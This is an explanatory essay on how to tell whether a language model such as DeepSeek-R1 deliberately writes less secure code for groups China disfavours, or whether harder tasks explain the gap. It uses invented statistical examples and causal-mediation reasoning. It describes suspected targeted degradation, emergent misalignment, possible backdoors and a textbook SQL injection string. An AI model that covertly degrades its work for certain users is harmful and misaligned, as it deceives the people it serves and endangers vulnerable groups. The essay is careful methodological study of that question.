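# Separating targeted degradation of generated code from the difficulty of the task

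## What is claimed, and how a harder task can produce the same result

A large share of programmers now rely on large language models, which can write code from a description in ordinary language. Some security researchers say that certain models write less secure code when told it is for a group the Chinese government dislikes. The claim became widely known through *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by the American security firm CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced vulnerable code more often when its instructions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In the worst case, the rate of vulnerable code rose by almost half.

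Later tests of similar claims have had mixed results. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for a US government user, while the one American model did not. Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (2026), written on behalf of a company that offers to remove such biases, reported a smaller gap of the same kind in one Chinese model. A group of independent researchers, one of whom posts as gersonkroiz, tried and failed to reproduce CrowdStrike's result, though they say their own approach may be the reason. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found no systematic link between a user's persona and security flaws, but it tested two Western models and used personas built from demographic details.

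People have already drawn large conclusions from the positive results. Booz Allen wants the US government to ban the Chinese models it tested. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) reports that a Republican congressman took CrowdStrike's findings as proof that the Chinese Communist Party will use any tool to undermine American security. Uren thought the technical evidence did not entirely justify this reading. A more ordinary possible explanation is that software for these groups is often harder to write securely, whoever it is for and whichever model writes it. Distinguishing this from targeted degradation requires some basic concepts from software security and an understanding of how language models work.

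### Vulnerabilities, prompts and chance

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or to take control of the machine. Many vulnerabilities are small. Suppose a club's website looks up members by name, and the programmer builds the database query by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

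If a visitor types *Maria*, the database looks for Maria. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark closes the name early and the rest becomes part of the command:

```
SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row and the database returns the whole membership list. The remedy is to send the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as an instruction:

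```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The two versions behave identically for honest visitors until one enters a name containing an apostrophe, such as O'Brien. A programmer who checks only that the site works will probably not notice the difference.

Researchers classify such flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each kind of weakness. The query above is an example of CWE-89, SQL injection, named after the language used to query most databases. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) groups it with the injection flaws. It lists CWE-306 (a sensitive function with no login check) and CWE-798 (a password or key written into the code itself) under authentication, and CWE-327 (weak encryption) under cryptography. Models avoid some flaws more reliably than others. In tests by the security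 company Veracode (2026), they avoided SQL injection 84% of the time but avoided log injection, which lets an attacker plant false entries in a program's records, only 13% of the time.

Models can make such mistakes without anyone pushing them to. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Iha et al., 2026) explains that the training objective rewards code that runs and does what the request literally asks, and most requests leave security out. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* attributes the mistakes to the training data, since models learn from public code that is full of bad practices. A model asked for an encryption function may well copy an outdated method and leave the secret key visible in the code. For passwords, a secure site stores only a hash, a scrambled version computed after adding random text called a salt, so that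 a thief who copies the database cannot simply look the passwords up. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) criticizes the need for developers to request even these basic measures by name to get better results.

A security-relevant decision is one where a wrong choice creates a vulnerability, such as how to store a password or how to build a database query. Some programs involve dozens of these decisions and others hardly any.

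Most of the tests at issue name the audience in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Whoever deploys the model normally writes it. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* shows how the testers built theirs. They began with "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and added a phrase such as "for a United States federal agency". The request for a particular program followed. The added phrase is an audience label, the part of a prompt that identifies who the code is for. The task content is what the software has to do (its features, data, programming language and security requirements).

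The same prompt, sent twice, usually produces two different programs. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw near the beginning, such as another library for handling logins, can change the rest of the program and create different opportunities for error. A single run is therefore, in Booz Allen's words, "one sample from the distribution". Testers want to know the vulnerability rate, which is the share of scored responses that contain at least one vulnerability, and a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of it.

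Five runs of a prompt give only a rough estimate of how often a model writes vulnerable code. Suppose a model writes vulnerable code 20% of the time for each of two prompts, and a tester runs each prompt five times. Each batch of five has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of containing no vulnerable programs and about a 26% chance of containing two or more. The chance that one prompt produces none while the other produces at least two is about 17%. The tester might then easily suspect bias in a model that has none. CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times for this reason and pooled the answers over many tasks.

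More runs will take care of bad luck. They are no help if the two prompts ask for different amounts of work.

### How the task can do it alone

CrowdStrike's most vivid example is a web application for a Uyghur community. According to Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*, the prompt asked for a platform where members could network, discuss religion and culture, and arrange meetings. DeepSeek-R1 produced an application with a sign-up form, a database of usernames and passwords, and an admin panel. The application didn't check who was logged in, so anyone on the internet could open the admin panel. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. It then asked for a football fan-club website, and that code had some flaws, but far less serious ones.

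A fan club's site can manage with a fixture list, some photographs and the secretary's address. A platform for a persecuted minority has to keep strangers out, so it needs accounts, along with stored passwords, sessions (the means by which a site remembers who has logged in), a way to reset forgotten passwords and somebody who can remove members. It may well need encrypted messages too. Each of these features adds decisions that affect security. The worst flaw in the Uyghur application was a missing login check, which cannot occur on a site without logins.

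CrowdStrike describes the second request only as a more innocent scenario, a football fan-club website, and does not say whether it listed the same features. Journalists filled the gap in opposite ways. VentureBeat wrote that the researchers had resubmitted an identical request in a neutral setting, that the flaws had disappeared, and that political context alone had therefore made the difference. But CrowdStrike's own account has flaws in the fan-club sites as well. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* described the fan-club prompts as simpler. If VentureBeat is right about the request, the comparison counts heavily against the model. If TechRadar is right, any model might have produced much the same contrast. (CrowdStrike's main experiment, which put different audience labels on the same 50 coding tasks, is much less open to this objection.)

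A little arithmetic shows how quickly extra features can add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model gets each security-relevant decision wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. A program with *k* such decisions then contains at least one vulnerability with probability

1 − 0.95ᵏ

This comes to just under 10% for a simple page with two decisions and 40% for an application with ten. The model is equally likely to make a mistake at each decision in both programs, yet the application is about four times as likely to be vulnerable. Real decisions are not independent, and some are much harder than others, so the formula can't be used to estimate the actual figures.

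Suppose those two rates, 10% on simple pages and 40% on login or payment work, are the same no matter who is asking. Two audiences each send the model 100 requests, and 80 of the requests from audience A involve logins or payments, compared with 20 from audience B. These figures are also invented.

| | Login or payment work | Simple pages | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience A | 32 vulnerable of 80 | 2 vulnerable of 20 | 34 vulnerable of 100 |
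| Audience B | 8 vulnerable of 20 | 8 vulnerable of 80 | 16 vulnerable of 100 |

Audience A gets vulnerable code 34% of the time and audience B 16% of the time. Within each kind of work the two audiences' rates are the same, so the whole difference comes from what they asked for. Anyone who saw only the right-hand column would wrongly conclude that the model treats A more than twice as badly.

Statisticians call a factor like this a confounder. It is associated with the supposed cause (here, the audience) and separately affects the outcome (the security of the code), so it can produce a difference between the groups even if the supposed cause has no effect. Both links are necessary, because if the two audiences sent the same mix of requests, the difficulty of login work would raise both rates equally, and if login work were no harder than a simple page, the mix would not matter.

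A tester who wants realistic prompts can unintentionally introduce a confounder. If they imagine what a Uyghur human-rights group would plausibly need, and then what a football club would need, they will write two quite different specifications. Making the prompts more realistic may therefore make the comparison worse.

Confounding can also hide a real bias. In a variant of the invented example, the model does treat audience B worse, with rates of 15% on simple pages and 45% on login or payment work. Since most of B's requests are for simple pages, its overall rate is still only 21%, against 34% for A. B therefore looks favoured, even though the model treats it worse on both kinds of work. So discounting a reported gap a little for task difficulty is not enough, because the correction may go in either direction.

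### Three explanations for a real effect

Targeted degradation means that a model produces worse output because of the audience label, beyond what the task explains. If the effect exists, it has three possible causes according to the Washington Post report that first described CrowdStrike's findings, quoted at length in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*. The model may be following government directives to sabotage its help, its training data may contain poorer code from regions such as Tibet, or it may infer from what it has learned about a group or region that flawed code is the fitting response.

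CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the matter, but it leans towards a version of the third explanation. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line may have taught it, as a side effect, to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association then worsens its work on unrelated tasks. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when narrow training leads to bad behaviour more broadly. Evidence for deliberate sabotage is thin. Booz Allen, which is far more alarmed about Chinese models, says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that no solid evidence has ever supported officials' fears of hidden backdoors in these models.

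The term "targeted degradation" covers all three possibilities and implies no intent. Each possibility assumes that the audience label made the code worse. In the example with rates of 34% and 16%, there would be no sabotage or association to find, because the model does work of the same quality for both audiences. The first question to settle is therefore whether the label has any effect when the task is the same.

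## Find out how much task content alone changes security

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that changing the task often shifts the security of generated code by tens of percentage points, even when no prompt names an audience. The direction of the shift is hard to predict. Testers could mostly ignore a shift of a point or two, but one this large is worth knowing about before they test a label on a fixed task.

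### Counting the decisions

The earlier formula works for any error rate *p*: a program with *k* independent decisions contains at least one vulnerability with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At an error rate of 5%, a program with twenty decisions is vulnerable 64% of the time. Small differences in *k* matter too. Going from four decisions to six raises the rate from 18.5% to 26.5%, an increase of 43%. That is close to the worst case CrowdStrike reported, and a password reset and a file upload might be enough to cause it. (CrowdStrike's main experiment avoided this problem by keeping the tasks the same.)

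Real mistakes tend to occur together, although the formula treats each decision as independent. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own, on real C and C++ projects. The agents produced secure, working code 25 to 49 percentage points less often when the existing code around their task was insecure. The gap was still 11 to 32 points when the agents were warned not to copy bugs or given general reminders about security. An agent that copies an insecure pattern from a project may well repeat it at every similar decision. In a new program, an early choice of framework could have the same effect, since only some frameworks check inputs by default.

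In an invented example, half of a model's programs start from a good framework, with a 1% chance of error at each decision, and half start from a bad one, with a 9% chance. The average chance of error is still 5%, but the results differ from those of the simple formula.

| Decisions in the program | Every decision at 5% | Half the programs at 1%, half at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% vulnerable | 9.6% vulnerable |
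| 10 | 40.1% vulnerable | 35.3% vulnerable |
| 20 | 64.2% vulnerable | 51.5% vulnerable |

When errors cluster in some programs, more programs have no errors, so the rate rises more slowly as programs grow. In the extreme case, where the decisions in each program are either all right or all wrong, the rate stays at 5% however many decisions there are.

*AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing the formula. They produced 40 specifications for web backends (the server side of a web application) and checked the models' programs by attacking them. The backends had one, about three or about five endpoints, the addresses at which a server accepts requests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the test, wrote working code about equally often for all three sizes (81%, 84% and 83% of the time). Its code was both working and secure 36%, 40% and 25% of the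 time, so about 56%, 52% and 70% of its working programs were vulnerable.

The largest backends were the least secure, as the formula predicts, but backends with three endpoints were slightly more secure than those with one. The rate of insecure code also rose less than the formula predicts. On average, the researchers tested the smallest backends for fewer than two kinds of weakness and the largest for 3.5. If each kind counted as one decision, a rate of 56% on the smallest backends would imply roughly 80% on the largest. This check is rough because each group contained only 10 or 20 specifications, so a few unusual ones could shift the figures. But it suggests that a tester can't calculate the expected difference just by counting features.

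### Some decisions are much harder than others

One reason is that *p* varies widely, and even a short, harmless-sounding request can make a mistake very tempting. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which *AutoBaxBuilder* builds, includes a calculator with a single endpoint that receives a sum such as `1 + 2*3` and returns the answer. The easiest way to write this in Python is to pass the text to `eval`, which runs whatever it receives as code. An attacker can then send a command instead of a sum and take over the server. Secure calculators were on average 15% longer than insecure ones because they had to check the input first. Across all the tasks, the difference was about 6%.

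Vero and colleagues also list the weaknesses that each of their 28 backends could expose. A click counter has two, while a service that stores users' secrets has five, including SQL injection, poorly protected credentials and faulty permission checks. But a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a higher vulnerability rate, because models handle some of these risks well. When von Arx and colleagues applied their own attacks to working versions of a recipe-sharing site, about 96% withstood SQL injection, but only 38% withstood cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other visitors will open.

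Nor are the most sensitive-sounding tasks always the worst. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave seven models 100 prompts in each of five categories. The average vulnerability rates were:

| Category | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Input handling | 56% |
| Authentication | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

The order is the reverse of what you would expect if passwords and encryption made a task harder, but it may not hold elsewhere. The memory prompts asked for C or C++, where programmers must manage memory by hand, and the researchers' own company built the tool that looked for flaws. A tool that is especially good at finding arithmetic errors will make arithmetic look especially dangerous.

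The choice of language and framework is also part of the task content. Vero and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 model performed worse with less popular frameworks, and that even its working programs in them were more often vulnerable. If the prompt for one audience specifies a Python site and the prompt for another specifies a Rust site, the prompts may differ in difficulty even when the requested features are the same.

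Some evidence suggests that the task also determines which mistakes appear. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave three chatbots the same three requests for office scripts. For example, all three email scripts had a flaw that let malicious text in the recipient list interfere with the message template. But nine scripts is a very small sample, and the reviewing model was told to report at most five flaws in each, so the similar totals for the three chatbots mean little.

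Vulnerability rates are much higher in larger projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 features from open-source projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature insecurely, and someone had later fixed it. The researchers removed each feature and asked coding agents to write it again. The best combination of agent and model produced a working feature 57% of the time, but about four in five of those were vulnerable.

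Newer models are far better at getting the feature to work. Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security* (2026), which the security firm commissioned from an independent researcher, reran the benchmark with four of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to the Indian technology publication Express Computer, the models got the feature working in 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of solutions both worked and avoided the flaw in question. Checkmarx instead gives the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code. Either way, more than half of the working solutions were vulnerable.

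The choice of tasks helps to explain such high rates, because a human had already made a security mistake on every one of them. The same model would look much safer on a random selection of features. Tasks that involve the same type of weakness aren't equally hard either. On access-control tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that a third of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions for developer tools were secure, but none of those for data science were. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were zero for developer tools and 17% for data science. These groups of tasks are small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the differences are a reason not to assume that two access-control tasks are interchangeable.

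### How well the prompt describes the task

Prompts for the same software can leave the model with different amounts to guess. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote four versions of each of 165 programming tasks. The versions range from a precise request like an expert engineer's to a vague one like a novice's, with missing details and sometimes contradictory requirements. The researchers kept the prompts similar in length and did not mention security. They then tested ten models on the tasks and counted vulnerabilities only in code that worked.

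| Type of weakness | Expert prompt | Intermediate prompt | Junior prompt | Novice prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and exceptions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Protection mechanisms, including cryptography | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Injection | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| Calculation | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |

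Vague prompts harm access control most, because the model has to work out for itself who should be allowed to do what. Wang and colleagues suggest that cryptography depends more on remembering the right library, so a poor description does less damage. Injection flaws show no steady trend. The researchers think precise prompts may sometimes lead a model straight to the obvious solution, which for a database query is to join pieces of text together.

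The novice prompts are an extreme case, since few testers would deliberately include contradictions. But going from an intermediate to a junior prompt adds almost 13 points to the access-control rate, and a tester could easily cause a difference that large by accident. Someone who has often used a football club's website but never visited a Tibetan cultural association's will probably describe the first more precisely. The association's code might then have more missing permission checks, even if the word "Tibetan" had no effect on the model.

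Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, also found that vague requests produced insecure code. They tested eight models in nine languages. When the requirements were ambiguous ("implement a login API"), 66% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 52% when the request conflicted with good security practice, for example by asking the model to turn off certificate checks. The researchers suggest that an obvious conflict makes models more cautious. But the two groups of prompts also asked for different software, so the 14-point gap could come partly from the tasks themselves.

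### Changes in wording that leave the task alone

An audience label adds words to a prompt, and added words can change the code even when their meaning is irrelevant. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made tiny changes to prompts for three open models. In one case, they asked a DeepSeek model for a function that unpacks an archive into a chosen folder, and the code it wrote checked that no file would end up outside that folder. When they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the prompt, the model left out the check. An attacker could then use a specially made archive to write files elsewhere on the machine.

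Chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. When they ran each original prompt three times, the test results disagreed in only 2 of 324 cases. Most typos don't have this effect, and some make the code safer. Across the whole experiment, though, the changes did more harm than good, especially in two of the three models.

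Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, removed one grammatical unit at a time, such as a phrase or a clause, from 150 prompts. Most removals made little difference. In Python, the three models wrote vulnerable code for 37% to 41% of the original prompts and 39% to 45% of the shortened ones. (The paper's text describes the shortened prompts as safer, but its own table shows a higher rate for all three models.)

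Wording may not have caused even this small increase. Long prompts have more pieces to remove, so they account for more of the 4,320 shortened versions than short prompts do. If long prompts describe harder tasks, the average will rise even if the removals have no effect. The same problem affects the paper's finding that cuts near the end of a prompt are the most dangerous. For two of the models, every Python program was vulnerable when the missing words came from the sixth sentence. But only prompts with at least six sentences could be cut there, and the researchers compared these programs with the rest of the dataset instead of with programs from the same prompts. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the missing words with differences between the tasks.

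Wang and colleagues give a better idea of the size of the noise, because they paraphrased every prompt twice and compared the averages for the original and paraphrased prompts over the same tasks. Within each type of weakness, the highest and lowest of the three averages usually differed by 1 to 5.5 percentage points. Some of that difference is chance. Still, if a tester finds that a label raises the rate by three points, a harmless paraphrase could have done the same.

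The noise can be far greater on a single task, because changing one letter of the prompt may turn a secure program into a vulnerable one. Averaging over many tasks reduces it. Suppose rewording a prompt typically moves a task's vulnerability rate up or down by 20 points, with no pattern from one task to the next. The average would then typically move by about 9 points over five tasks (20/√5) and about 3 points over 50 tasks (20/√50). Running the same prompts more often doesn't reduce this noise, because each run repeats the same wording. Testers can measure the noise directly by adding placebo labels, such as "for a local football fan club", to the same tasks.

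### Whether sensitive requests make models more careful

Task content could also make code for vulnerable groups more secure. A model asked for a secure messaging platform might write safer code because the request mentions security, and this could hide a real bias against the audience.

*SecureVibe* (2026) offers some support for this idea. It examined the steps coding agents took to reach working solutions. Secure solutions involved more planning for security risks (a correlation of 0.29), more code written to prevent them (0.47) and more security tests (0.20). Anything that prompts an agent to do these things more often could plausibly help, although these correlations don't prove it.

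Studies that explicitly tell models to write secure code get widely varying results. Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow security best practices on 50 prompts, and the average vulnerability rate fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. Mistral Large improved by 12 points, while Llama 3.3 got 2 points worse. Llama's change amounts to one program out of 50, so it is almost no evidence of an effect. The improvement was in authentication and cryptography. Memory errors hardly changed, even though the instructions mentioned guarding against integer overflow, the usual cause of those errors.

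Express Computer reports that in the Checkmarx study, reminding the model to follow best practices raised the share of secure, working solutions for features in real projects by just 1 to 8 points. Asking the model to map out possible threats before writing code raised the share much more, to between 43% and 49%. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid, the share of secure, working features rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

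Security reminders work best when the model can already write the secure solution but doesn't by default. In *BaxBench*, the code generated for a logging app and a message board was mostly insecure without reminders and almost entirely secure with them. Vero and colleagues also found that a general reminder clearly helped models trained to reason at length before answering, but had no significant effect on the others. So the same sensitive wording might make one model's code more secure and leave another's unchanged, which matters when testers compare models.

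Ma and colleagues got much larger improvements, with vulnerability rates falling by 37% to 45% depending on the model. However, besides asking for care, some of their revised prompts listed particular risks, and others changed the specification to remove a conflict with good practice. Where the specification changed, up to 19% of programs went from secure to vulnerable after the revision, and the net improvement shrank to 12 points.

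The 19% figure is weak evidence that security advice sometimes backfires. The researchers generated the programs with a lot of randomness and compared them in pairs. Before the revision, 48% of programs in this group were secure. If the average improvement was 12 points, 40% were still vulnerable afterwards. Two unrelated draws would then go from secure to vulnerable 0.48 × 0.40, or about 19%, of the time.

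Extra care also has to offset the added risk from extra work. Take the earlier example of a simple page with two decisions and an application with ten, both with a 5% error rate per decision. If the sensitive request makes the model careful enough to cut its error rate to 4%, the application will be vulnerable 34% of the time instead of 40%, which is still more than three times the rate for the simple page. To match the simple page, the model would have to cut its error rate to about 1%. The reminders in most of these studies reduced errors far less than that, but a reduction as large as the one for *BaxBench*'s message board could come close.

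These experiments all mentioned security to the model explicitly. A phrase like "for a Uyghur human-rights group" only implies that somebody might attack the site. It could make the model more careful, or it could lead the model to add logins and encryption that nobody asked for, creating more opportunities for mistakes. Both could happen in the same program.

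## Decide which effect of the audience is to be measured

A tester has to exclude from the comparison any differences in what the two audiences ask for. Features the model adds without being asked are harder to classify, because the audience label caused them.

### Different requests and different guesses

When two audiences send different requests, the task content is a confounder. This happened in *SecDrift*, where Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested the effect of industry wording on nine coding tasks. They gave seven models, six of which produced code, a neutral version of each task and versions for eight sectors, such as healthcare and nuclear power. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs written for the neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written for the sector prompts. Chance could easily explain the gap, but the sector prompts also asked for somewhat different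 software. The sector wording changed the inputs or structure of six tasks, and in three tasks it changed what the program had to do.

Two tasks accounted for the whole gap, and both differed between the neutral and sector prompts. For a task that involved opening files, the neutral prompt asked for a function with two inputs, while the sector prompts fixed the folder and left only one. The flagged share fell from 16% to 1.4%, perhaps because there was less to get wrong. Other prompts kept each task intact and replaced only the terminology, for example "patient database" for "database". Scanners flagged 13.2% of those programs, almost the same as the neutral rate.

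Keeping the request the same removes the confounder, but the label can still change what the model builds. If the request is for a site where members can post events, a model might add invitation codes and encrypted messages for a Uyghur association but not for a football club. The added features are then a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its outcome. The label leads the model to add features, and each one is another place where a flaw can occur.

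Language models do fill gaps in this way. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied only a product's price. When the price was higher, the model also assumed the shopper had paid more last time and that a competing product cost more. People make similar guesses. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked Americans about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Those told it was a democracy were more likely to assume it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States, even when the description mentioned none of these.

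CrowdStrike argues that its labels were irrelevant to the coding tasks, so they should not have affected an unbiased model's code. This doesn't quite follow, because an unbiased model might still add features to suit a Tibetan organization.

### Four ways to measure the difference

Let Y(a, t) be the vulnerability rate for audience *a* and task *t*. The sensitive audience is *a* = 1 and the comparison is *a* = 0, which may be another audience or no label. The two normally send the requests t₁ and t₀, respectively. *f* stands for the features of the finished program, where those matter too.

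| Quantity | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | Y(1, t₁) − Y(0, t₀) | How much more often does this audience end up with vulnerable code? |
| Total effect | Y(1, t) − Y(0, t) | Does the label make the code less secure when the request is the same? |
| Direct effect | Y(1, t, f) − Y(0, t, f) | Does the model build the same features less securely? |
| Excess effect | Total effect in the suspect model − total effect in reference models | Does this model react to the label more than others do? |

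The raw gap matters to anyone who wants to protect users. If Uyghur groups end up with vulnerable software twice as often as football clubs, a charity that offers free security reviews should probably start with the Uyghur groups, whatever the cause. But the raw gap is a poor guide to the model's behaviour because it combines two differences:

Y(1, t₁) − Y(0, t₀) = [Y(1, t₁) − Y(0, t₁)] + [Y(0, t₁) − Y(0, t₀)]

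The first bracket is the effect of the label on the sensitive audience's requests. The second is the effect of sending different requests. In the earlier invented example where the model treated audience B worse, A's rate was 34% and B's was 21%, a raw gap of 13 points. If B had sent A's requests, its rate would have been 39%. A's harder requests therefore added 18 points to the gap, and the model's better treatment of A reduced it by 5.

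The total effect is the relevant one when a programmer is deciding whether to tell the model who the client is. CrowdStrike's main experiment measured it by putting different labels on the same tasks. The result also depends on which prompts are compared. CrowdStrike compared its highest rate, 27.2% for "an industrial control system based in Tibet", with 19% for prompts with no label. The difference of about 8 points is the effect of the whole phrase. A model might infer extra requirements from "industrial control system" alone, so measuring the effect of "Tibet" requires comparing the phrase with and without the place name.

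The direct effect is the best test of whether the model does worse work for one audience. CrowdStrike's preferred explanation, that DeepSeek-R1 has learned to associate certain groups with bad things, implies that the model will write the same login less securely for those groups. A total effect alone is weaker evidence for this, because the label may only have led the model to add the login.

The excess effect is relevant to whether a developer is responsible. If models from many companies all write less secure code for Uyghur groups, it is harder to blame something specific to DeepSeek's training. The code may still be unacceptable, because all the models may share a fault. Testers can also divide one model's change by another's instead of subtracting, a choice that is part of comparing models.

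### A label that adds four decisions

Suppose, with invented figures, that a prompt asks for a page where an association can publish its events. Without a label, the model writes a program that involves four decisions that affect security. With the label "run by Uyghurs", it adds a login, which involves four more: how to store passwords, how to keep visitors logged in, how to reset a forgotten password and which pages to protect. With or without the label, the model has a 5% chance of getting each decision wrong, independently of the others.

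The vulnerability rate rises from 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴) to 33.7% (1 − 0.95⁸), so the total effect of the label is about 15 points. But the direct effect is zero, because the two rates are equal when both programs have a login (33.7%) and when neither does (18.5%).

Now suppose that the label also makes the model more careless, so that its error rate per decision goes up from 5% to 7%.

| Request | No label | With label | Change in points |
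|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the features | 18.5% | 44.0% | 25.5 |
| Specification without a login | 18.5% | 25.2% | 6.6 |
| Specification with a login | 33.7% | 44.0% | 10.4 |

(The changes are calculated from the unrounded rates.) The direct effect is larger with a login because a program with a login involves more decisions that carelessness can affect. A tester who lets the model choose the features sees only the 25.5-point change and can't tell how much of it is due to carelessness.

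The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele devised a way to split such a total into four parts, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas. If the program without a login is the reference, carelessness alone accounts for 6.6 points and the added login alone for 15.1. The model's carelessness with the login it added accounts for another 3.7. The fourth part is zero because the unlabelled program already has the reference features.

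If the reference models also add a login but keep their error rate at 5%, their total effect is 15.1 points. The suspect model's excess effect is then 10.4 points, the same as its direct effect with a login. The two effects match only if all the models add the same features. A model that adds more features than the reference models can have an excess effect even if it builds each feature with the same care for every audience.

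### Whether the extra flaws count as degradation

People can reasonably disagree about the version of the example where the error rate stays at 5%. One view is that the model has not treated the Uyghur association worse, because it did more work of the same quality, as a thoughtful human contractor might. The login may even make the association safer overall. Without one, the events page has no passwords to steal, but anyone can read it, including the people the association fears. A count of vulnerabilities doesn't measure the protection the login provides.

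Discrimination law offers some support for this view. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) quotes an American court as saying that the central question in employment discrimination cases is whether the employer would have done the same thing if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Pearl takes this as a rough definition of a direct effect. An employer is responsible for the effect of race on the hiring decision, but not for the effect of race on an applicant's qualifications.

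The opposing view is that the association asked for the same page as everyone else and received a less secure program. An attacker can exploit the password reset regardless of why it was added. The comparison with hiring also has a weakness, because an applicant's qualifications exist before the employer sees them, whereas the model added the extra features itself. It is more like an employer who gives one group of workers a larger number of dangerous machines and points out that the accident rate per machine is the same for everyone.

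The opposing view seems right about the user's interests. If a label makes the model add features that it can't build securely, the total effect is a defect in the product, and the developer should fix it. But calling that defect hostility or sabotage would be misleading. The remedies also differ. A developer could address the added features by telling the model to ask before adding a login, but that wouldn't fix a model that writes worse logins for Uyghurs.

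### Why adjusting for the finished code can mislead

A tester who has only ordinary test results might try to find the direct effect by comparing programs of similar length, or with the same number of endpoints. This differs from the earlier comparison of login work with login work, because the audiences chose those tasks before the model wrote anything, while the length of a program is partly a result of the label.

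The adjustment gives a wrong estimate if something else affects both length and security. In another invented example, the model begins half of its runs with a careful plan. These runs produce vulnerable code 10% of the time, and the others do so 40% of the time. The label doesn't affect either rate or how often the model plans. Runs with a careful plan tend to be longer, and the label makes both kinds of run longer on average.

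| | Long programs | Short programs | All programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 8 vulnerable of 50 (16%) | 17 vulnerable of 50 (34%) | 25 vulnerable of 100 |
| With label | 17 vulnerable of 80 (21%) | 8 vulnerable of 20 (40%) | 25 vulnerable of 100 |

The label seems to do harm among both long and short programs, although it has no effect on security. Without the label, 40 of the 50 long programs come from careful runs. The label lengthens 20 programs from careless runs and all 10 of the short programs from careful runs. Careful runs then account for 50 of the 80 long programs and none of the short ones, so both groups look worse. If careless runs produced the longer programs, the same adjustment for length could hide real harm.

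In the earlier table of login work and simple pages, the right-hand column was misleading and the comparison within each kind of work was correct. Here it is the other way round. Which one is correct depends on whether the label could have changed the variable you are adjusting for, and you can't determine that from the numbers alone.

Epidemiologists have known about this problem for decades. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that adjusting for an intermediate step can give a biased estimate of the direct effect. They also showed that randomly assigning the treatment is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects, even if every patient receives each treatment in turn. Similarly, assigning labels at random ensures that nothing else differs systematically between the labelled and unlabelled prompts, but long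 and short programs may still differ in ways other than length.

Measuring more of the hidden causes doesn't always help. The label might lead the model to choose a different web framework, which then affects both the number of endpoints and the number of flaws. Ignoring the framework distorts the comparison, but adjusting for it in the usual way also causes problems, because the choice of framework is itself an effect of the label. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes the same difficulty in medical research.

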